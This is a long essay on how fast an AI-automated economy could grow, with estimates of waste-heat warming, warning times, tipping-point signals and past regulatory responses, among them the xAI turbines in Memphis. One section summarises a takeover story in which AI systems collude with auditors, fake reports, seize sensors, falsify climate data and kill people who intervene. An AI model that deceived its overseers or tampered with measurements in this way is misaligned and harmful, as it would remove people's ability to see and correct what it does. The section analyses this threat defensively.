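Energy makes a bigger difference. With factories running day and night, an economy that burned fossil fuels could double in less than 11 months, not counting construction delays or costlier mining. A nuclear-powered economy would take about 17 months and a solar-powered one about 18. The solar figure assumes batteries that last four hours, which the author accepts is too little. The table's third row is meant to cover replacing fossil fuels, but it adds much less time than these figures imply. Binder's article gives a more cautious estimate of the doubling time without fossil fuels, closer to two years than one. The fastest industrial explosion would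 therefore also add the most carbon dioxide to the air.

### A slow start

The economy couldn't grow at these rates immediately, because it produces too little of what that growth requires. Machinery is 1.1% of US output today and would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the transition industry by industry, assuming full automation from the start and no fall in anyone's consumption.

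Output of machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity and other utilities would be slowest, since they are already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. At present factory hours, their output would take 4.3 years to double, 1.9 more to double again and another 1.5 for the third doubling. Running factories day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays raise it back to about four. Binder's article summarises this as four years for electricity to double and two more for the second doubling.

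The result depends only weakly on how much people save. If they reinvested 30% of output and new equipment took a year to come into use, the first doubling would still take less than seven years. But that period begins only when AI and robots can do every job in the supply chain. If some jobs could not be automated for a decade, the fast growth would have to wait or would need human workers in the meantime.

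Growth could later become faster than the table suggests. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times of four to eight months using only methods that factories use now or have used before. An economy without human workers wouldn't need offices, for example. It could also build cheaper machines that wore out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. These estimates assume that AI eliminates all the time spent on permits and other regulation, so regulation could make actual growth slower.

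Power supply is the tightest physical limit. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that a solar-powered economy using present technology would take about 1.6 years to produce the electricity and other inputs needed to replace its power plants. Very thin panels designed to last one year instead of 25 could take about ten days to generate the energy used to make them, their wiring and their storage. The power system might then double in weeks, even counting the factories that build it. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and could easily take longer to double. The panels would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, or five times present energy use, unless engineers found other sources or designs.

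### What could slow it down?

Construction takes time, and delays cost more when growth is fast. If new equipment takes L years to come into use, the growth rate falls from r to g, where

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r at 0.8 a year, the economy would double in about ten months with no delay and in 17 months with a one-year delay. With that delay, making the machines twice as productive would cut the doubling time only to 11 months, compared with five if there were no delay. Most factories take one or two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The series finds that even a two-year delay for every building would lengthen the doubling time only from about 11 months to 17. Since builders commit materials gradually, a two-year delay corresponds to about four years of construction.

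That answers the objection for ordinary buildings, but specialised equipment could be harder. In the comments on the series, one reader argues that advanced chip factories might be the main obstacle because they are complex and slow to build. The author replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and that raising the industry's output could make up for long lead times, but admits they have not investigated this in detail. The model also ignores the years that customers now wait for turbines and transformers, on the grounds that they spend most of that time in a queue. Shortening the queue still requires more factories, so growth in the first few years could be slower than the model predicts.

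Some tasks might resist automation altogether. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that movement and perception are harder for computers than formal reasoning. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a physical task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless people or machines do ever more of it, or if each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. With unlimited computing power, human workers would remain necessary only if at least one essential bottleneck were infinitely expensive to automate. With limited computing power, a high but finite cost could be enough to keep them necessary.

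Binder replies that workers freed from the automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the rest. This assumes that people could move to the remaining jobs and learn them quickly. But even if a shortage of workers then stopped growth, humans could still be displaced, because 20-fold growth is more than four doublings, and energy use would have to double only three times for solar farms to cover an area as large as all cropland.

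Mining is only about 1% of output, so raw materials could become several times more expensive to mine without slowing growth much. Copper is one of the harder materials to supply. An economy ten times the present size would need more than five billion tonnes, compared with 800 million mined so far. The ore would be so poor that mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne, and if they had to use ordinary rock instead, extracting copper would take at least a hundred times as much energy. But aluminium, which is far more abundant, can replace copper in most electrical uses.

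Oil would run out much sooner. Building an economy four times the present size would use up most of what is left. Industry could switch to electricity, which would slow growth, or make liquid fuels from coal, which would add to the warming.

Weak demand might stop the later doublings of industrial output, but we can't rely on it to stop the first few. One reader of the series asks who would buy a car every other day, and argues that human demand should limit growth for as long as humans remain in control. Others answer that governments might put the extra output into an arms race, which has no natural limit. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings, not counting weapons or monuments. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, weak demand wouldn't stop even the later doublings,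 because machines become the main customers.

Binder accepts that regulation would also slow growth, but expects competition between countries to make a lasting halt very hard. Rules and local opposition already affect data centres, which house the computers that run AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that applications are overloading planning systems and communities are pushing back. The input-output tables contain no information about politics. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on a discussion forum similarly criticises Binder's work for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but offering "very little about its likelihood".

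Most economists expect far slower growth. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's analysis, which estimates that AI will add about 1% to US economic output over a decade, but objects that it assumes AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035, partly because it expects most of the gains to come in office-based services, which use little energy.

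The low forecasts assume that AI helps with some tasks while people continue to do the rest, whereas Binder's model assumes that people are no longer needed. Economic models can also give high figures if they assume this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* describes a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, the rate at which computers were improving. At 40% a year, output doubles about every two years. The same review reports that Davidson once put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, provided that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether and when full automation will happen, which can't be determined from the input-output tables.

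### How far away is it?

Current growth is much slower than these rates. World electricity use was 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). It grew by 3% that year, a rate at which it would double in 23 years. Total energy demand grew more slowly, according to the agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

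Data centres, which run ordinary internet services as well as AI, used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's electricity and 0.3% of all its energy. Their electricity use grew by 17% in a year, a rate at which it would double about every four and a half years. Use by data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. If use by all data centres kept growing at 17% a year, it would match the whole world's current electricity use in about 26 years.

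The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, twice as much as in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). This is much slower than explosive growth. In April, the agency projected 950 TWh.

Some parts of the AI industry are already growing as fast as Binder's automated economy. The world's stock of AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020, doubling roughly every 14 to 17 months. The IEA tracked 93 large AI data centres whose estimated capacity rose tenfold in two years, doubling about every seven months, to reach 17 gigawatts. That is still less than a thousandth of world energy use, and a small industry can grow this quickly by drawing chips, turbines and builders from a much larger economy. Shortages of memory chips and power equipment are already slowing the AI industry's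 growth, and the IEA expects them to last for years.

The number of industrial robots is growing more slowly. Factories had about five million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate the number doubles every eight years. Companies installed just over 600,000 in 2025, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. Most of these machines repeat a few movements, such as lifting parts or welding, and can't take over a worker's whole job.

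Humanoid robots might eventually do that, but companies bought only about 7,000 of them for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many went to firms that wanted data for training AI, and the carmakers testing them typically have fewer than ten each, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation begins, almost 3,000 times as many as companies bought in 2025. But the model also starts with almost none, so the small number of robots today is poor evidence that a rapid expansion must be decades away. Industry still lacks a machine that can reliably do most physical jobs, and once one existed, car factories could start making it in large numbers.

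## How long would people have between clear signs and serious harm?

If industry kept growing at its historical pace, people would have more than a century between the first clear warming from waste heat and dangerous heat. In an industrial explosion, they would have a few years, or less than a year if growth kept speeding up. Watching energy use and factory construction instead of temperature would give them several more years of warning.

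When growth is steady, the warning time is

W = D × log2(H / S)

where D is the doubling time, H is the level that causes serious harm and S is the level at which people notice the sign. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels.

Suppose that people notice waste heat once it has warmed the planet by 1 K, and that serious harm begins at 12 K, which could make large regions too hot to survive in. Industry would reach these levels at 83 and 1,060 times today's energy use, so people would have about 3.7 doublings of warning. Balbi and Lingam estimate that energy use has grown by an average of roughly 2% a year since about 1800, or one doubling every 35 years. At that pace, the warning time would be about 128 years. It would be about seven years if energy use doubled every two years, and less than four if it doubled every year.

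Accelerating growth would shorten this time further. If energy use sped up in the way Davidson and Hadshar expect for robots, it would double every year at first, and its growth rate would double after every three doublings. Industry would pass the 1 K level during the seventh doubling, when each doubling takes three months, and reach the 12 K level just over nine months later. If growth sped up smoothly instead of in steps, people would have about seven months.

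These figures are only calculations, and they assume that the energy comes from fuel or nuclear power, that the temperature responds at once and that nothing interrupts growth. If serious harm begins at 6 K instead of 12 K, the warning time is about one doubling shorter, which leaves 2.6 years if industry doubles every year and eight months if growth accelerates. With climate feedbacks, industry would reach both 1 K and 12 K the same number of doublings sooner, so the time between them doesn't change if growth is steady. If growth accelerates, feedbacks lengthen that time to about 14 months, because industry would pass both levels earlier, when it is growing more slowly.

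### Watching the causes

People would have more time if they watched energy use instead of temperature. The table shows how long they would have before industry reached the 12 K level. The last column assumes the accelerating growth described above.

| First sign | Doublings left | 35-year doubling | Two-year doubling | One-year doubling | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use is twice today's | 9.1 | 317 years | 18 years | 9 years | 4.4 years |
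| Energy use is eight times today's | 7.1 | 247 years | 14 years | 7 years | 2.4 years |
| Waste heat has added 1 K | 3.7 | 128 years | 7 years | 3.7 years | 9 months |

Early notice helps most when growth accelerates, because the first doublings take the longest. In that case, people who acted once energy use had doubled would have more than five times as long before serious harm as people who waited for 1 K of warming.

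Machine production would be an even earlier sign, because in Binder's model it doubles years before electricity does. Someone who noticed the boom in its first year could have about three more years of warning than someone who waited for energy use to double. Orders for turbines and applications to build power stations would come earlier still.

But early signs are easy to misread. A boom in factory building normally counts as good news, and most booms end long before industry spreads across the planet. A government that wanted to act early would have to argue that industry would double in size nine more times, when most voters had so far seen only cheaper goods.

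People would have less time to respond to the loss of land. If all new energy came from solar farms on cropland, and people noticed when the panels had taken 1% of it, total energy use could double about three times before all the cropland was gone. That would take three years if energy use doubled every year. Faster growth later on would hardly change this, because nearly all the loss would happen during the first three doublings. If people noticed only when an eighth of the cropland had gone, an area about the size of Mexico, they would have roughly two years, and food would become scarce well before the cropland ran out.

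### The ocean's delay

Temperature is a worse sign than the table suggests, because the ocean takes a long time to warm up. Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Transient Climate Response in a Two-Layer Energy-Balance Model*, describe this delay with two equations:

C dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − T0)

C0 dT0/dt = γ(T − T0)

The upper layer combines the air, the land surface and the top of the ocean, and it has warmed by T. The deep ocean has warmed by T0. F is the added heating in watts per square metre, λ is how much more heat the Earth sends into space for each kelvin of warming, and γ is how readily heat passes into the deep ocean. C and C0 are the heat needed to warm the upper layer and the deep ocean, respectively, by one kelvin.

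Geoffroy and colleagues fitted the equations to twelve detailed climate models. On average, λ was 1.11 and γ was 0.7 W/m² per kelvin. The upper layer's heat capacity, C, averaged 7.7 watt-years per square metre per kelvin, equivalent to 81 metres of ocean. The deep layer's, C0, averaged 106, equivalent to 1,110 metres. After a sudden change in heating, part of the response takes about four years and the rest takes around 250.

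If the heating grows steadily at a rate r, which is 0.69 divided by the doubling time, the share of the eventual warming that has already appeared is

λ / (λ + Cr + γC0r / (C0r + γ))

If heating doubles every 35 years, 62% of the warming that current power use will eventually cause has already appeared. This share falls to 25% if heating doubles every two years and 16% if it doubles every year, because most of the heat has entered the system too recently to have warmed the water. With yearly doubling, an observed warming of 1 K therefore means that warming will eventually reach about 6 K, even if power use stops growing.

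If power use stopped growing on the day people observed 1 K of warming, warming would still reach about 3 K after five years, 3.7 K after ten and nearly 5 K after a century, according to the equations. Shutting machines down would limit warming more than keeping their number constant, because machines that are off produce no waste heat.

The delay matters most if people can stop growth but can't reverse it. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the level that eventually causes 12 K of warming 0.9 doublings after people observed 1 K, so they would have 11 months instead of 3.7 years. If it doubled every two years, they would have just over three years instead of seven. But with yearly doubling, energy use would be about 180 times today's by the time thermometers showed 1 K of warming from waste heat, and people would almost certainly have noticed the power stations by then.

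Geoffroy and colleagues calibrated these equations on simulations of a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and checked them against a rise of 1% a year, so applying them to a doubling every year is a large extrapolation. The value of λ also differs between climate models, and changing it by one standard deviation in either direction puts the eventual warming anywhere from about 5 to 8.5 K. The equations probably exaggerate the delay on land, where people would take most of the measurements, because land warms faster than water and the upper layer averages the two together.

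### What people can already measure

Energy statistics are the most direct sign, but they are published late. World totals for a calendar year usually come out around the middle of the next one, so on average they describe energy use from a year earlier. If use doubled every year, actual use would already be twice the published figure, and people would have lost a year of warning. Monthly electricity data from grid operators would shorten the delay, though they may leave out power that factories generate for themselves.

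Satellites can monitor land use without anybody's permission. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land about every five days, in enough detail that a one-square-kilometre solar farm fills 10,000 pixels. Infrared cameras can pick out hot industrial sites. Solar panels covering even 1% of the world's cropland would take up 160,000 square kilometres, which would be close to impossible to hide from satellites unless someone controlled the images.

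Scientists can also measure how much heat the Earth is gaining. From orbit, NASA's CERES instruments compare incoming sunlight with the light and heat that leave. *State of CERES* (Loeb, 2026) reports that the Earth gained an average of 0.53 W/m² in the ten years to February 2010 and 1.25 W/m² in the ten years to February 2026. Ocean measurements provide a second record, since about 91% of the surplus heat goes into the oceans and only 1% into the air (Down To Earth, *Climate system ‘flashing red’*).

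This surplus is a better guide to future warming than today's temperature because it shows how far the planet's temperature lags behind the heating. For a similar reason, the World Meteorological Organization's article *Ocean Heat Reveals Earth's Energy Imbalance* (2026) describes climate change as primarily a story about energy.

Waste heat is still a tiny part of the surplus, but as it grew it would produce a distinctive pattern in these records. Heat from a reactor would warm the sea, but satellites wouldn't measure it as incoming energy because it doesn't arrive as sunlight. The ocean would therefore gain more heat than the satellite measurements showed, by an amount roughly equal to the waste heat.

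Comparing satellite and ocean records might let people detect waste heat once it had risen by around 0.3 W/m², or after about three doublings of energy use. This rough estimate is based on Loeb, in *Climate and Radiation Monitoring*, where both records show Earth's heat surplus roughly doubling between 2005 and 2019. Their trends differ by 0.07 W/m² per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.29. A fast change would leave scientists only a short, noisy record to work with. They also use ocean data to set the average level of the satellite record, so they could look only for a change in the difference between the two. Even if detection took four doublings, it would come well before 1 K of observed warming, which would take about seven and a half doublings at one per year, including the ocean's delay.

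The satellite record may soon depend on a single instrument. In Stockholm University's *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (2025), the climate scientist Thorsten Mauritsen warns that NASA will soon retire CERES and is building only one replacement, Libera, for launch in 2027. If Libera failed in the early 2030s, Mauritsen says, "we are running our climate blindfolded". NASA has no formal plan for a successor to Libera, according to Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is rising much faster than scientists expected*. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) warns that political and funding decisions threaten the ocean measurements too.

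Air sampling works well for gases that spread around the world. The concentration of carbon dioxide now rises by roughly 2.5 parts per million a year, and a doubling of emissions would soon push the annual rise well outside its normal range. Air samples have also exposed secret emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Water monitoring is much patchier, because most pollution is local and laboratories usually test for substances they already know about. A new industrial chemical could spread for years before anyone looked for it.

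### Would statistical warning signals help?

Some harm could come suddenly, if heat pushed an ice sheet, a forest or an ocean current past a tipping point, after which it would keep changing by itself. Researchers look for statistical signs that a tipping point is near. The best known is *critical slowing down*: as a system loses stability, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances such as an unusually warm year. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely, and the swings grow larger. If the system recovers at a rate α and someone measures it at intervals of Δ, the correlation between one measurement and the next is

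φ = e^(−αΔ)

With yearly measurements, a recovery rate of 1 per year gives a correlation of 0.37, while a rate of 0.1 gives 0.90. At the tipping point the recovery rate falls to zero and the correlation reaches 1.

The method depends on conditions changing slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) tested it on four simple models, including a harvested population and a polluted lake. The warning signals became harder to detect when the system responded more slowly or the pressure on it rose faster. The deep ocean and the ice sheets respond very slowly, so the method is poorly suited to them even at today's rate of warming.

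Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, simulated populations under harvesting that increased at different speeds. Faster increases brought earlier collapses, which left shorter records and weaker warning signals. But when they compared only the last 240 or so measurements before each collapse, faster increases gave stronger signals, because the population had lost more stability over that period. Van der Bolt and colleagues instead spread a fixed number of measurements over the whole decline and still found weaker signals under fast change. The advantage Clements and Ozgul found would help little in an industrial explosion, because the 3.7 years of warning at yearly doubling would provide only 44 monthly measurements.

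Fast change can also tip a system that would have survived the same change at a slower pace, even without any earlier loss of stability. *Critical slowing down* may then give no useful warning. In the model studied in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015), both of the usual indicators rose only after the rate of change had peaked. Warnings can also fail when one system's tipping affects another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes cases in which the first system gives a warning but the second does not.

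Newer methods do better by including the outside pressure on a system. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly a simplified description of a system fits its behaviour as outside conditions change. In simulations of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries heat and salt through the ocean, this measure separated runs that tipped from runs that did not, even under rapid change where the usual indicators failed.

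Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, calculate how far a system is from the boundary between recovering and tipping. This boundary moves as conditions change, and a system can briefly cross an ordinary tipping threshold and still recover if the pressure on it drops soon enough. Their method performed well on a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, but it requires knowing how the pressure will change.

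That requirement applies generally. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that under rapid change, warnings depend on knowing the future pressure on a system as well as its present state and trend. In an industrial explosion, that pressure is whatever industry builds next. Even with the best climate statistics, people would therefore need forecasts of factory and power station construction, and they could use those forecasts themselves as a warning.

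### Could the measurements be wrong?

The main objection to all these warning times is that AI systems might control the instruments people rely on for warning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes how this could happen in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, AI systems run factories, warehouses and investment funds. Soon people can't follow what the systems are doing, so they judge them by results, such as whether profits rise and cities stay safe.

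At first, people can fix what goes wrong. One factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results with no real revenue behind them. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while making sure all messages from it look fine. People respond by adding sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising AI systems for deceptions discovered later. The systems learn to make sure nothing looks wrong, even in a later investigation.

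Meanwhile, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and industrial centres spring up in empty regions. Eventually, the systems take over the sensors. They insert security flaws, destroy instruments and replace the data with good news, so the readings stay perfect while humans lose everything. They also stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

Christiano presents this as a worse outcome than expected, partly because people would probably have more time to solve the problem with AI's help. A reader asks why AI inspectors would not earn rewards by exposing the plan. Christiano replies that they would if they could explain it, so the plan would have to involve steps that people couldn't recognise as harmful even after someone pointed out the risks. This is a demanding condition, and it is easier to imagine an obscure change to a computer network meeting it than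 a solar farm built over a wheat field.

Some physical signs would be hard to fake, because doing so would mean deceiving a very large number of people separately. People can read a glass thermometer, see that the fields have gone, notice that they can't afford bread, or collect air in a flask and analyse it with equipment that isn't connected to any network. But most of these signs come late. The early signs, such as world energy totals and the planet's heat balance, depend on a few satellites and databases, which would be much easier to corrupt.

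Side-effect displacement also gives AI systems less reason to tamper with measurements than they have in Christiano's story. A system that only makes steel gains nothing by falsifying ocean temperature readings, but it would have a reason to if a regulator fined its factory whenever the readings were too high. AI systems would therefore have the most reason to falsify the measurements that are most useful for enforcement. One partial defence would be for people to keep control of some simple instruments and never use their readings to train or reward an AI system.

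Sensors are also corrupted only in the last stage of the story. Well before that, people can see the enormous solar farms and know they no longer understand the economy. They could still shut down the new factories, but any country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals militarily, so construction continues.

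## How quickly have societies stopped harm from industry?

Societies have taken anywhere from a few weeks to many decades to stop a growing harm. China locked down Wuhan 23 days after it reported the first cases of COVID-19. Governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer 13 years after the first warning, and they have known about global warming for much longer without stopping the growth of carbon dioxide emissions. If industry doubled every year, a response as fast as Wuhan's would come in plenty of time, but the pace of the response to global warming would be far too slow.

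| Harm | First warning | Agreed sign | Binding rule | Harm begins to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | Late 1990s |
| Illegal CFC-11 | 2018 | 2018 | Already in force | 2019 |
| Global warming | 1896 | 1990 | 1997, for rich countries only | Not yet |
| COVID-19 in Wuhan | December 2019 | 20 January 2020 | 23 January 2020 | February 2020 |

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. At the time, nobody had observed any damage to the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

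CFC makers disputed the idea that their products damaged the ozone layer, but many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. Production of the two main CFCs had doubled every five to seven years until 1974. It then dipped, recovered as other uses grew, and by 1987 was roughly back at its 1974 level.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in a decade. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, which would have let chlorine keep building up. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

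The response therefore took just over two years from the discovery of the ozone hole, or 13 from the hypothesis. The phase-out in rich countries came about 22 years after the hypothesis. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

CFCs were unusually easy for governments to restrict. A small number of companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply and could expect to sell the replacements. Spray cans worked just as well with cheaper gases. The people at risk also included voters in rich countries, who were afraid of skin cancer and had political influence.

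### Catching the cheats

By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had banned nearly all CFC production. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at a US government laboratory, and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as before 2012, which meant that roughly 13,000 extra tonnes were being released each year. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where campaigners found foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheap. China inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 world emissions of CFC-11 had fallen back to about their earlier level.

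It took around five years to discover the emissions and about a year to stop them. The response was quick because the treaty, the national laws and the substitutes already existed, and because nobody powerful wanted to defend the foam makers.

### Carbon dioxide

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, which is close to modern estimates. The IPCC published its first report in 1990. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target.

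Fossil fuel emissions have roughly doubled since the 1979 report. Counting from that report, the response has lasted 47 years, and by the strict definition it hasn't ended, because emissions are still growing. But the response has had some effect. Growth has slowed a great deal since the 2000s, and Britain now emits only about half as much as in 1990.

Fossil fuels lacked almost everything that made CFCs easy to ban. Nearly every firm and household used them, the substitutes were expensive for decades, and many of the worst effects fall on people who are poor or not yet born. A country that cuts its emissions also bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals. An AI-driven industrial explosion would be more like fossil fuels than CFCs, because its products would be useful to almost everybody.

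### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best evidence that governments can act quickly against something that doubles quickly. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. Infections were doubling about every six days, so they could have grown roughly fourteenfold by the time Wuhan locked down on 23 January. Taiwan's government had created an emergency command system after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on the day of China's report, and recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

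Britain confirmed its first Covid-19 cases on 31 January 2020 and locked down 52 days later. By then infections were doubling every three or four days. In June, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told Parliament that locking down one week earlier would have cut the death toll by at least half.

The British delay did harm, but 52 days is still much faster than 13 years. Response times evidently vary, even for governments. Governments locked down because hospitals were filling up and ministers were catching the disease. Lockdowns also needed no new technology, and people expected them to end.

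Societies might not act as quickly against automated industry, because an industrial boom wouldn't send large numbers of people to hospital early on. By the time it visibly hurt people, they might depend on it for food, electricity and defence, so switching it off could look more dangerous than leaving it on.

### How far industry could grow during the response

An industry that doubles every D years grows during a response of R years by a factor of

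2^(R / D)

The table applies this formula to the historical response times. One column uses the current growth rate of world electricity use, which doubles about every 23 years, and the other two use growth rates possible with full automation.

| Response | Length | 23-year doubling | Two-year doubling | One-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan lockdown | 23 days | 1.00 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
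| Illegal CFC-11, from discovery | 1 year | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Ozone hole to treaty | 28 months | 1.07 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| Ozone hypothesis to treaty | 13 years | 1.5 times | 91 times | 8,192 times |
| Ozone hypothesis to phase-out | 22 years | 1.9 times | 2,048 times | 4 million times |
| Climate, by Lenton and colleagues' estimate | 30 years | 2.5 times | 33,000 times | 1 billion times |

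Even during a slow response, industry growing at today's rate would only double or triple in size. If it doubled every year instead, it would grow about 8,000-fold in 13 years. If energy from fuel or reactors grew that much, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface close to boiling.

The warning sign may come well before the limit, so not all of this growth is overshoot. Suppose energy use doubles every year and the 13 years begin when it reaches twice today's level. Waste heat would then cause 12 K of warming, the limit, after about nine years, and energy use would end up some 15 times too high. If the 13 years began only when waste heat had warmed the planet by 1 K, energy use would end up more than 600 times too high. A 28-month response would finish before the limit in either case. But if growth accelerated, people who waited for 1 K of warming would have only nine months to respond.

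The largest numbers are physically impossible, because industry would run out of fuel or room first. The formula also assumes that growth continues undisturbed until the response is complete, which can be very pessimistic. For example, CFC production barely grew in the 13 years before the ozone treaty, because consumers and a few national governments had already cut back.

### Exponential growth bias

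People also tend to start late because they underestimate compounding, a habit psychologists call *exponential growth bias*. In experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of the participants commonly gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

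Later research is a little more encouraging. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in March 2020 that Americans tended to assume the coronavirus was spreading at a constant rate rather than exponentially, but that warning them about this mistake raised their estimates and their support for social distancing. People may find such a warning easier to apply when the numbers are in the news every day. Factory output isn't in the news every day, and a public that expected it to grow in a straight line would think it had decades left.

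### The turbines in Memphis

AI data centres already provide a small test of how quickly institutions restrain a fast-growing industry. In June 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would build a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, and it soon began installing gas turbines to power the machine. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, published by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), gives a timeline of the dispute that followed. SELC represents xAI's opponents in court, so its account is partisan.

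Residents noticed the turbines first. On 1 August SELC asked the county health department for the turbines' permits, and the department found none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, but aerial photographs in April showed 35. When the mayor claimed that only 15 were running, SELC obtained thermal images showing more than 30 running. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June that it would sue. xAI then removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

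That response took about a year and applied to only one site. Two weeks after the county approved the permit, an xAI affiliate bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary" and needed no permit. Neighbours began complaining about the noise in November 2025. *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to the NAACP's complaint, the site had at least 27 turbines by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The number of turbines later reached 69.

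The NAACP sued that month, seeking up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). The maximum penalty, charged every day, would total about $45 million a year, or 0.2% of the $20 billion that xAI has announced for Southaven. The company also began construction there without the required water permits. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the company told investors the fines for this might reach $6.1 million. Because these penalties are small relative to the investment, it makes commercial sense to build first and pay them later.

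In June the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security", and tried to have the suit dismissed. In October a judge refused to dismiss it, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's own motion and found that the turbines were not mobile, but had not yet decided whether to order them shut down. The state regulator replied that the ruling did not bind it. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal, Setty reports in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

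SpaceXAI has agreed with the state to remove the temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). Bennett's *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (2026) reports that the company had switched off 11 by the end of August. The regulator then let some of the others run for five extra months because the permanent turbines were late.

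If xAI keeps to the schedule, almost three years will have passed since SELC first found that the Memphis turbines had no permits. A 1.2-gigawatt (GW) gas plant with a permit will replace the unpermitted turbines in Southaven. Permits can make a power station cleaner, but xAI will have more than twice the gas capacity in Southaven that the NAACP's complaint described. Local people found the turbines quickly, with cheap tools and no help from the company, so detection was not the main problem.

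### Does local opposition slow the build-out?

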